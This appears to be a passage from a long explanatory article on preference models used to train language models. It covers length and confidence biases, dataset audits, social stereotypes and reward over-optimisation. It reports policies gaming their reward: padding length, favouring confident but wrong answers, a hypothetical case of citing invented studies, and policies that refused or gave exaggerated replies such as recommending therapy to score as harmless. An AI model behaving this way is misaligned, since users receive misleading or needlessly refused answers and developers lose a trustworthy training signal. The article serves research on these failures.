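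Changing a word or two sometimes moved the score. In a summary about someone pining after "a guy", a labeller changed the phrase to "my ex", and the score rose by 0.69. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that increase means a 67% chance that people prefer the new version. The model also wrongly lowered the score by 0.64 when a labeller corrected "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone" in a story about a woman who smashed the writer's phone.

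Other tests used artificial summaries. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the summary that the researchers considered better.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post's title | The title of another post on the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| The post's first three sentences | The same sentences in a random order | 68.1% | 75.5% |
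| The post's title | The title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| The poster's own summary | The same summary with "What should I do?" added | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The last test used a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice. The smaller model usually scored the summary higher with the question added, probably because so many other posts in its training data do ask for advice. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake, but it did much worse with the repeated title, which adds length but no information.

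The larger model also undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter. It gave these a higher score only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred them 76.4% of the time. A separate breakdown of the edits, with slightly different figures, includes the improvements that made a summary longer:

| Improvement | Larger model prefers it | People prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the summary shorter | 66.0% | 76.2% |
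| Makes the summary longer | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| All | 83.7% | 85.6% |

These averages imply that only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary, so most of the problem doesn't show in the overall figure. The bias is the gap of 10 to 14 points between the model and people on the shorter improvements. A higher score for a longer summary is not a bias in itself, because people also preferred the longer improvements more often.

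### How much of the gain is length

Policies trained against a preference model usually write longer responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the rise in score comes from the extra length. They trained policies with 7 billion parameters on three kinds of comparison: human-labelled answers to general questions (WebGPT); technical answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by votes; and conversations in which a program had instructed a model to write one good and one bad reply (RLCD).

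The researchers grouped responses by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the average scores from before and after training within each group. Suppose training lengthens responses from 100 to 200 tokens and raises the average score by 1. If 100-token responses score the same before and after training, and so do 200-token responses, the whole gain comes from length.

| Comparisons | Rise in average score | Rise at equal length | Share of the rise not due to length |
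|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The WebGPT figure is the least certain because responses grew from 100 to 230 tokens on average, so few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the policy closer to the starting model, the share not due to length was 15%. Stack Exchange responses had little room to grow because they were already close to the length limit before training.

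Singhal and colleagues then replaced the preference model with a formula that ignores content:

score = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The score is highest when a response has the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. On WebGPT, a panel of AI judges preferred the policy trained on this score to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned score. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack Exchange. AI judges may favour long answers, so the test does not show that people would find the two policies equally good.

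But length alone does not explain why the judges liked these responses. When the researchers took the longest of eight WebGPT responses from the starting model, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, although it averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the length-trained policy. Training on length without the KL penalty also worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages padding and repetition, so the policy has to reach the target length by adding description, which would mean that rewarding length partly rewards detail.

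### A weak pattern in the labels, a strong one in the scores

Labellers' preference for longer responses does not seem strong enough to explain how closely preference models' scores track length. The longer response won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack Exchange and 63.1% in RLCD. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the preference model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

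To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap on each training comparison over several passes through the data. For most comparisons the gap stayed near zero, which means the model never learned to tell the responses apart. Where the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer response higher, whether or not that response was labelled as preferred.

A preference model can depend heavily on length even if length predicts the labels poorly. On the WebGPT comparisons, predicting a 55.7% chance that the longer response is preferred lowers the average loss only to 0.687, from 0.693 for predicting 50% every time. But the full WebGPT model was right only 61.5% of the time, so it had learned little else that was useful, and length accounts for much of the variation in its scores. The Alibaba team's models relied on length most heavily early in training.

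### When a longer response is better

A longer summary can include more of the important points. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate news summaries from 1 to 7. Summaries that copied an article's first three sentences averaged 6.23 and the reference summaries 5.54, but the copied summaries were about 50% longer. The researchers fitted a formula relating rating to length. It predicts that the copied summaries would average 5.68 at the references' length, so length accounts for about 80% of the difference.

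Ratings for coverage, the amount of important information a summary includes, closely followed the overall ratings. For a policy trained on Reddit posts, whose news summaries averaged 175 characters, an extra 100 characters went with a rise of 0.87 in the overall rating. For the reference summaries, which averaged 314 characters, the rise was 0.14. Extra length probably helps most when a summary is too short to hold the main points, although the rise for the copied sentences, which averaged 475 characters, was 0.34, larger than for the shorter reference summaries.

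A correlation between length and score can't show whether longer responses score higher because they cover more or because the model is biased towards length. The edits can show this because people judged the same pairs as the model. The repeated title can too, because its extra words are useless. Statistical corrections for length remove the credit for padding, but also the credit for useful information that needed the space, so they can make a thorough response look worse than it is.

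The right length also depends on the reader, which is one reason labellers so often disagree about it.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the training data:

- They balanced the lengths by removing comparisons until the longer response won as often as the shorter one, for each size of length difference.
- They kept roughly half of the comparisons, choosing those on which an earlier model had been unsure.
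- They added mismatched pairs, in which a response that had lost its original comparison wins against a response to a different prompt. Length does not help with these pairs, but relevance to the prompt does.

The table shows the accuracy of each preference model, followed by the correlation between its scores and length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
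| Balanced lengths | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Unsure comparisons only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation between length and score on two datasets, but accuracy on WebGPT fell almost to chance. Some of that loss is unavoidable if the test set's labellers also favour longer answers, because a model that ignores length can't predict choices that depend on it. Balancing barely reduced the correlation on RLCD, so imbalanced labels can't be the only cause. Adding mismatched pairs was the only change that reduced the correlation on every dataset without lowering accuracy.

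Balancing worked best on Stack Exchange. The policy trained with the balanced preference model wrote responses of 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy, and the AI judges preferred its responses 57% of the time. On RLCD, the judges preferred the policy trained with the same approach only 44% of the time. Changes to the reinforcement learning itself, such as a penalty for long responses, led to shorter responses than ordinary training, but still longer ones than before training.

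Skywork's improvement on the hard pairs in RM-Bench suggests that newer preference models rely less on presentation. The benchmark varies both length and formatting, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from relying less on length.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) give the preference model four measurements of each response alongside its text: its length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how similar it is to the prompt. On Anthropic's comparisons, adding these measurements raised performance from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

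The gain comes from all four measurements together, and Oprea and Bâra found that each had only a weak effect alone. Better label prediction does not necessarily mean less bias. If labellers favour long replies too much, a model that is given the length can reproduce that bias more closely.

### Confident wording and factual errors

A preference model can learn to penalise factual errors only if labellers notice them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well people notice such errors. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. Another group checked the texts for ten kinds of error, such as a false claim, repetition or a refusal to answer.

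The researchers fitted a formula to predict a response's overall rating from its errors. Refusals lowered ratings the most. Factual errors lowered them much less, as did inconsistencies, where the text misrepresents information from the request. An inconsistent summary misrepresents its source, which is one of the most serious faults a summary can have, but labellers' overall ratings can fail to reflect it.

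The checks were unreliable too. To test workers' attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression seems to have influenced their judgement of the facts.

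In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether confident wording hides errors. They gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. In two other instructions, they asked for complex or simple language. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 of the models' texts for errors. For each kind of error, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves, because the instructions could also change how many errors the models made.

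Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did. The gap was larger for confident texts and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Complex language, by contrast, barely changed the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors, although the researchers found fewer errors in the more complex texts.

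Texts rated as more confident also got higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run either way, since people may also perceive a good answer as confident. The hidden instructions used to change tone are better evidence because the researchers controlled them, but they also changed length and content. The researchers' own checks are also imperfect, because the researchers knew what they were testing.

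The experiment measured people, but a preference model trained on such labels would probably learn to favour a confident tone and give too little weight to some false claims. This fits the worst mistakes of Anthropic's model, in which it scored polished but misleading answers far above admissions of ignorance. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and well-motivated labellers might reduce the problem.

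### Auditing a dataset without choosing the features in advance

The experiments on length and confidence started with a feature that researchers already suspected. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a method that finds the features automatically. It has three steps:

1. An existing model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The method subtracts one response's list from the other's. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair. A positive value means that response A has more of the feature, a negative value means that response B does, and zero means that the feature does not distinguish them.
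2. A language model reads five pairs with large values for a feature and describes what separates the responses, for example "uses emojis". Another language model applies this description to 300 other pairs. If its answers do not match the feature's values well enough, the researchers drop the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 survive.
3. A formula then relates each surviving feature to people's choices, while allowing for the difference in length:

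P(A chosen) = σ(a + b × feature + c × length difference)

Here a, b and c are constants fitted to the labels, and b measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. If b is 0.4 and two responses would otherwise be equally likely to win, a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 60%.

The first two steps, which do not use the labels, identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences between responses on which a dataset could reveal people's views. The third step finds expressed preferences, the features that predict which response people chose. If both responses in every pair are secular, for instance, the dataset cannot show whether people prefer religious or secular answers.

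Which features appear to raise a response's score depends on where the responses came from. In both the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, people were asked to start conversations about their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from a single model prompted to give four responses with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they discuss the environment or give practical steps. The same labellers could therefore seem to care about different things in the two datasets. Developers can check how responses differ before they pay for any labels.

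The researchers compared the method's predictions on seven datasets with those of an ordinary preference model with 3 billion parameters. The features had an average AUC of 0.672 and the preference model 0.766, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, about four active features per pair recovered 67% of the preference model's gain over chance.

Some Community Alignment labellers explained their choices in writing, and the features also matched many of these explanations, even though the method never used them. In a check by a language model, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random.

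The remaining third of the gain could come from rarer features, from features that the descriptions miss, or from how well a response fits its prompt, which the method can't measure because it uses only the responses. The method also can't show how much labellers value correctness. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding, partly because the lists of numbers are unlikely to record whether an answer is right.

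### Conflicts between datasets

In almost every dataset, people tend to choose direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences vary by dataset. The table shows how a response's chance of winning changes when it has each feature, with length held equal. The Anthropic data includes comparisons about both helpfulness and harmful replies.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
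|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite answer without qualifications | +8 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM | States definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
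| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues chose a set of general features and had a language model look for them in 10,000 comparisons from each dataset. Responses that made flippant jokes instead of giving real advice were more likely to win in the Reddit and Chatbot Arena data, but more likely to lose in Anthropic's. Arena voters favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's labellers strongly disfavoured it.

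The datasets conflict most seriously over refusals. In the Arena examples the researchers read, refusals were often appropriate responses to toxic requests, but lost to responses that complied. Anthropic's labellers preferred the refusals in such cases. A preference model trained on both datasets therefore gets contradictory labels for similar requests.

People do not always prefer confident wording. Reddit voters and Anthropic's labellers favoured definite answers, but PRISM's labellers, who often discussed topics such as abortion and religion, disfavoured definite opinions. In Community Alignment, saying that the answer depends on the person made no clear difference. A preference for confidence may be reasonable where the uncertain reply is merely unhelpful, and many of the uncertain replies in Anthropic's data express confusion or avoid answering. However, a preference model could learn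 to penalise all uncertainty, including an honest admission that the answer is unknown.

All of these figures are correlations, and Movva and colleagues caution that a feature associated with winning may not be why people chose the response. People wrote the jokes on Reddit, while an early language model wrote those in Anthropic's data, so the jokes may differ as much as the audiences' tastes.

Sustainability is a clearer example. Three quarters of Community Alignment's labellers describe themselves as politically left or centre, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the 34-point drop. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A preference model could still learn this accidental correlation and give low scores to any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about the environment.

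For refusals, the researchers also took the 1,000 Arena comparisons in which a refusal most clearly lost to an unsafe answer and reversed the labels so that the refusal won. They trained preference models with and without this change and tested them on RewardBench 2. Accuracy on the safety questions, where guessing gets 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and performance on the other questions stayed about the same. This shows that the original labels on such comparisons caused much of the unsafe scoring, though it does not establish why voters chose as they did.

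### Social bias

A preference model may also give higher scores to responses that repeat stereotypes. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested whether models that do better on benchmarks are less prone to this. They evaluated 27 models, including both dedicated preference models and policies trained with DPO. Of these, 24 had published scores on the original RewardBench.

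The main test, StereoSet, pairs a short context with two possible next sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. A model with no overall leaning would score each kind higher half the time. The table shows the results for an earlier Skywork model with 8 billion parameters.

| Stereotypes about | Pairs | Contradicting sentence scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
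| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite tendencies cancel out. The religion result comes from just 78 pairs and could be due to chance, but the split between gender and race is common. Of 16 dedicated preference models, 12 clearly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured occupational ones, and none clearly favoured the opposite in either category. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven favoured its opposite.

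Ghazaryan and Dönmez then compared these results with the models' RewardBench scores. In the table, 1 means that models with higher RewardBench scores always did better on the measure, 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means they tended to do worse.

| Measure | All 24 models | 13 dedicated preference models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
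| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |

Higher RewardBench scores therefore went with less racial and religious stereotyping, but not clearly with less gender stereotyping, and neither gender figure is statistically reliable. The relationship for race and religion disappeared when the researchers compared only models built on the same family of language models, so it may have little to do with the benchmark. Some families avoid these stereotypes and also happen to produce high-scoring preference models, so a developer can't assume that raising a model's RewardBench score will make it less biased.

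A second test, Winogender, changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone at work, such as "he" to "she" in a sentence about an engineer. The Skywork model gave the male version the higher score in 73% of 240 pairs, while the Eurus model gave the female version the higher score in 65%. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, the pronoun must have caused the difference in scores.

The preference model ArmoRM was almost perfectly balanced on Winogender, but it favoured gender stereotypes on StereoSet more than any of the other four models the researchers studied most closely. The tests measure different things. A model that favours "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers could have no overall preference for either pronoun and still favour stereotypes.

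Avoiding stereotypes can also reduce relevance. Another version of StereoSet pairs a stereotypical sentence that follows from the context with an irrelevant one. Four of the five models chose the relevant sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs. The fifth, InternLM2, which had avoided stereotypes most in the main test, chose the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs. Best-of-N sampling with such a model could select a response that does not address the request over a relevant one.

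This result depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers explicitly asked for a continuation of the text, InternLM2 chose the relevant sentence 87% of the time, but it also began to favour stereotypes slightly in the main test. On Winogender, a similar instruction reduced the Skywork model's preference for male versions from 73% to 61%. All these tests use short sentences instead of full replies, so they can reveal a bias but don't reliably show how large it is in ordinary use.

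## What happens when a preference model is used to improve a language model

An accuracy test uses a fixed set of responses. But when developers train a language model to get higher scores from a preference model, the language model's responses change, and training favours any kind of response that the preference model overrates.

Suppose the starting language model cites an invented study in one of every 1,000 responses, and an otherwise reliable preference model scores those responses far too highly. The flaw would barely affect the preference model's accuracy. With best-of-16, the chance that at least one candidate cites an invented study is only 1.6%, but with best-of-1,000 it is 63%. Reinforcement learning can amplify the problem further, because each such response gets a high score and training then makes similar ones more common, until most responses may cite invented studies.

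Over-optimisation begins when a higher score from the preference model no longer means better responses. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### The training reward

Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarisation policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each step. The policy writes a whole summary and then receives one reward:

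reward = score − β × log(policy's probability of the summary / starting model's probability of it)

The second term, averaged over the policy's summaries, is β times the KL divergence. If β is 0.05 and the policy is 100 times as likely as the starting model to write a particular summary, the penalty is 0.05 × log(100), or 0.23, so the summary's score has to be 0.23 higher to offset it.

Besides keeping the summaries close to the training data, the penalty discourages the policy from writing the same few phrases every time.

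Developers have chosen very different strengths for the penalty. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001. The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the policy's reward, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

### Policies that people preferred

Stiennon and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on human preferences to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers preferred its summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. Training on human preferences therefore improved quality more than a tenfold increase in size did.

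The 6.7-billion-parameter policy won even more often, about 70% of the time. Its summaries were longer than the posters', and after a correction for length it won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its advantage over an imitation-trained model of the same size.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top rating to 45% of the larger policy's summaries, 23% of the posters' own and 20% of those from the imitation-trained model. The policy improved on accuracy, coherence and especially coverage.

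The policy could also summarise news articles, although it had been trained to summarise only Reddit posts. Its news summaries were rated almost as highly as those of a model of the same size trained on news summaries, and they contained about half as many tokens.

For general assistance, Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to produce good replies. Crowdworkers preferred the replies of their best policy to the writers' replies about 57% of the time. They caution that this result may not reflect performance on real tasks.

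In both projects, the judges came from the same groups as the people who labelled the training data, so the results can't reveal mistakes that those labellers made consistently.

### When a higher score means a worse summary

To find out how far they could raise the score, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their preference model. They varied β, so some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own.

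With light optimisation, people liked the summaries more, as the preference model predicted. With stronger optimisation, the predicted win rate kept rising but the actual win rate fell. Eventually the preference model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

The researchers used best-of-N to select summaries by ROUGE, an older formula that counts words shared with a reference summary, and separately by preference-model score. Quality peaked with less optimisation under ROUGE than under the preference model, and at a much lower win rate.

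ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. It matched labellers' choices about 57% of the time on pairs from the imitation-trained models, but about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on pairs from a policy trained on human preferences. The preference model still matched labellers' choices on 62% of those pairs. A measure may therefore separate poor summaries from average ones but be useless for choosing between good ones.

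Over-optimisation can affect one quality while another still has room to improve. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any sensitive message, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. The policies' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well inside it. Refusing is an easy way to score highly on harmlessness, but there is no equally simple way to be helpful. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

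### Checking one preference model against another

Asking people to judge a policy throughout training is slow and expensive. Bai and colleagues use a cheaper check. They split the comparisons in half and train a preference model on each half, then train the policy against one model and score its replies with both.

The two scores stayed close until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the score used in training exceeded the other by a growing margin.

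The researchers repeated the test with preference models and policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger preference models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually received low scores from the largest preference model.

The test can't detect errors that both preference models share. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, working under the same instructions. If these workers often preferred a confident wrong answer to an admission of ignorance, both models would learn to score such answers higher. A policy that gave more of these answers would then get higher scores from both models, and no gap would appear. Agreement between the two scores is therefore weaker evidence of quality than a fresh human judgement. When crowdworkers compared versions of the policy directly, the improvement they reported did not match the improvement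 the scores predicted.

Bai and colleagues also noticed that for much of training, the score rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in score took about four times the KL divergence. They suggest this happens because a small change to the policy changes the average score in proportion to the size of the change, but changes the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size.

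### Measuring over-optimisation with a simulated labeller

Tracing the full rise and fall in quality takes far more human judgements than most projects can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter preference model from the InstructGPT project. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the response it scored higher as the better one. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller preference models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against the smaller models. Because they treated the large model's score as the true quality of a response, they could measure the quality of any response without paying for more labels.

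For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows directly from N:

KL = log N − (N − 1) / N

This gives 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality closely followed these formulas:

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

In these formulas, α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. This β is unrelated to the penalty above. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-N gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. The gain falls back to zero when d is 5, and further optimisation makes the responses worse than the starting model's.

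Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it still fitted up to N = 60,000. The formula is therefore more convincing than if they had chosen it after seeing all the results.

The experiments also showed what affects the size of the problem:

- Larger preference models had a lower β, so quality peaked at a higher level.
- More comparisons generally helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the preference models were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, while four times as many comparisons made a substantial one.
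- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. Its true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
- Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak in true quality.

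### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Gao and colleagues separate two causes of over-optimisation. One is random error in the scores. If true quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better in quality, and error accounts for the other point. Selecting for high scores then raises quality by less than it raises the score, but still raises it, so random error of this kind can't explain why quality falls.

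The more likely cause of the fall is that optimisation produces responses unlike any in the training data. Longer answers may always have been better within the range of lengths the preference model was trained on. If the model extends this pattern to answers of any length, a policy can keep raising its score by writing more, long after the extra text stops being useful. The researchers had seen InstructGPT policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

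The simulated labeller makes the experiment possible but also limits it. Real labellers sometimes choose responses that only look good. The experiment leaves out this error because it defines the large model's choices as correct. The large and small models were also built on the same family of language models, so they may share mistakes. Both limitations suggest that over-optimisation could be worse with real human labels.

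Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train without a separate preference model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same reinforcement learning formula fits these methods' results, with GPT-4 as the judge.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They assume that the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that no method can gain more than:

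gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. The data limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which suit the prompt. Even a perfect preference model can only pick the best of those, and the best of n draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as n grows.

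With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the data limit is 3.9 standard deviations, and doubling the comparisons raises it to only 4.1. The formula also suggests stopping optimisation when the KL divergence reaches 7.6, because the limit stops rising there and further optimisation risks lowering quality. Doubling the data moves that point to 8.3.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a preference model with 70 billion parameters as the simulated labeller. They trained preference models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used best-of-N with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For each preference model, they recorded the highest true quality across all values of N.

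For the smallest model, the predicted curve, √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, while √M explained 80% and a straight line 57%. The benefit of more data therefore clearly shrinks quickly, but the two best curves fit this model's results too similarly to tell which is right. For the two larger models, the predicted curve fitted significantly better when the labels were free of noise. The pattern also held, though slightly less closely, when random noise had changed about a third of the labels.

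The researchers also approximated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring responses, with similar results. They did not train a policy or use human labels. The formula applies to comparisons chosen in advance, so it does not predict how much a developer could gain by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict a better policy?

If accuracy on a benchmark predicted how well a preference model works in use, developers could choose one without running expensive training. Malik and colleagues tested whether accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts this. They used an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model from the Allen Institute for AI to generate 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. They then used each of 113 preference models to pick the best response.

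A preference model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses it selected in best-of-N sampling. Scores on the factuality questions were the best predictor of that quality. The correlation is strong, but best-of-N sampling closely resembles the benchmark, since both involve finding a good response among several.

The link between a preference model's benchmark score and the resulting policy's performance was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tulu model against each of 17 preference models. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO on similar comparisons averaged 60.3. Preference models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies that performed about as well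 as the DPO version.

Some of the highest-scoring preference models barely improved the policy. They had been trained from a different version of the language model than the policy, for example Meta's Llama Instruct instead of Tulu. Results also dropped when the preference model was trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training method of a high-scoring preference model to one's own base model, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

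Accuracy on individual users' preferences is an even less certain guide to response quality. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six preference models on pairs of good responses in which only one response met a particular user's criteria. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy on these pairs and the quality of the responses produced with it was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues call the correlation strong, and it was higher than for two earlier benchmarks, whose correlations were at most 0.14. With only six models, however, correlations this low could easily be due to chance.

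### Why an accurate preference model can train a policy slowly

A preference model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow when a preference model gives similar scores to the responses a policy usually writes, even if it ranks them all correctly. They measure how similar the scores are by their variance across the policy's responses.

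Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is good, B is mediocre and C is terrible. The policy writes A and B about half the time each and almost never writes C. The table shows the effect of one training step with each of three preference models, keeping the step size the same.

| Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance | Chance of A after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
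| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.0625 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.0006 | 51% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 | 62% |

Each training step raises the probability of response A in proportion to how far A's score is above the average. When A scores 1 and B scores 0.95, that gap is tiny, so the policy hardly changes. The preference model that wrongly ranks C above B improves the policy fastest, because the policy almost never writes C and the mistake has no effect yet.

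Razin and colleagues proved that, for ordinary language models, the minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer.

They also tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using the preference model ArmoRM as the simulated labeller. They trained five preference models on different mixtures of the policy's responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. For comparison, they made a version of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but moved the scores closer together. The table shows three of the five trained models and the altered ArmoRM, with all scores on a common scale.

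| Preference model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained on an even mixture | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| ArmoRM with scores moved closer together | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The altered ArmoRM improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate preference models did. In the first few passes through the prompts, one of the trained models worked better than ArmoRM, although ArmoRM's scores were the measure of true quality. With longer training, the gains from the trained models levelled off sooner, and quality sometimes fell.

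After one pass, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94, so both matter. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, partly because the models included one designed to be accurate and slow.

The table also shows why a benchmark can mislead. The model trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the three on UltraFeedback's responses but the least accurate on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that such models were poor at improving the policy and tended to cause over-optimisation.

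Variance also depends on the policy, since a preference model may separate one policy's responses well and give another's nearly equal scores. When the researchers trained several policies against four public preference models, the best preference model differed between policies. High variance alone was not enough. Training against the preference model with the highest variance raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and the policies' true quality did not rise to match.

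Best-of-N avoids the variance problem because it uses only the preference model's ranking of the responses. A perfectly accurate preference model is therefore always the best choice for best-of-N, which helps explain why RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results much better than reinforcement learning results.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

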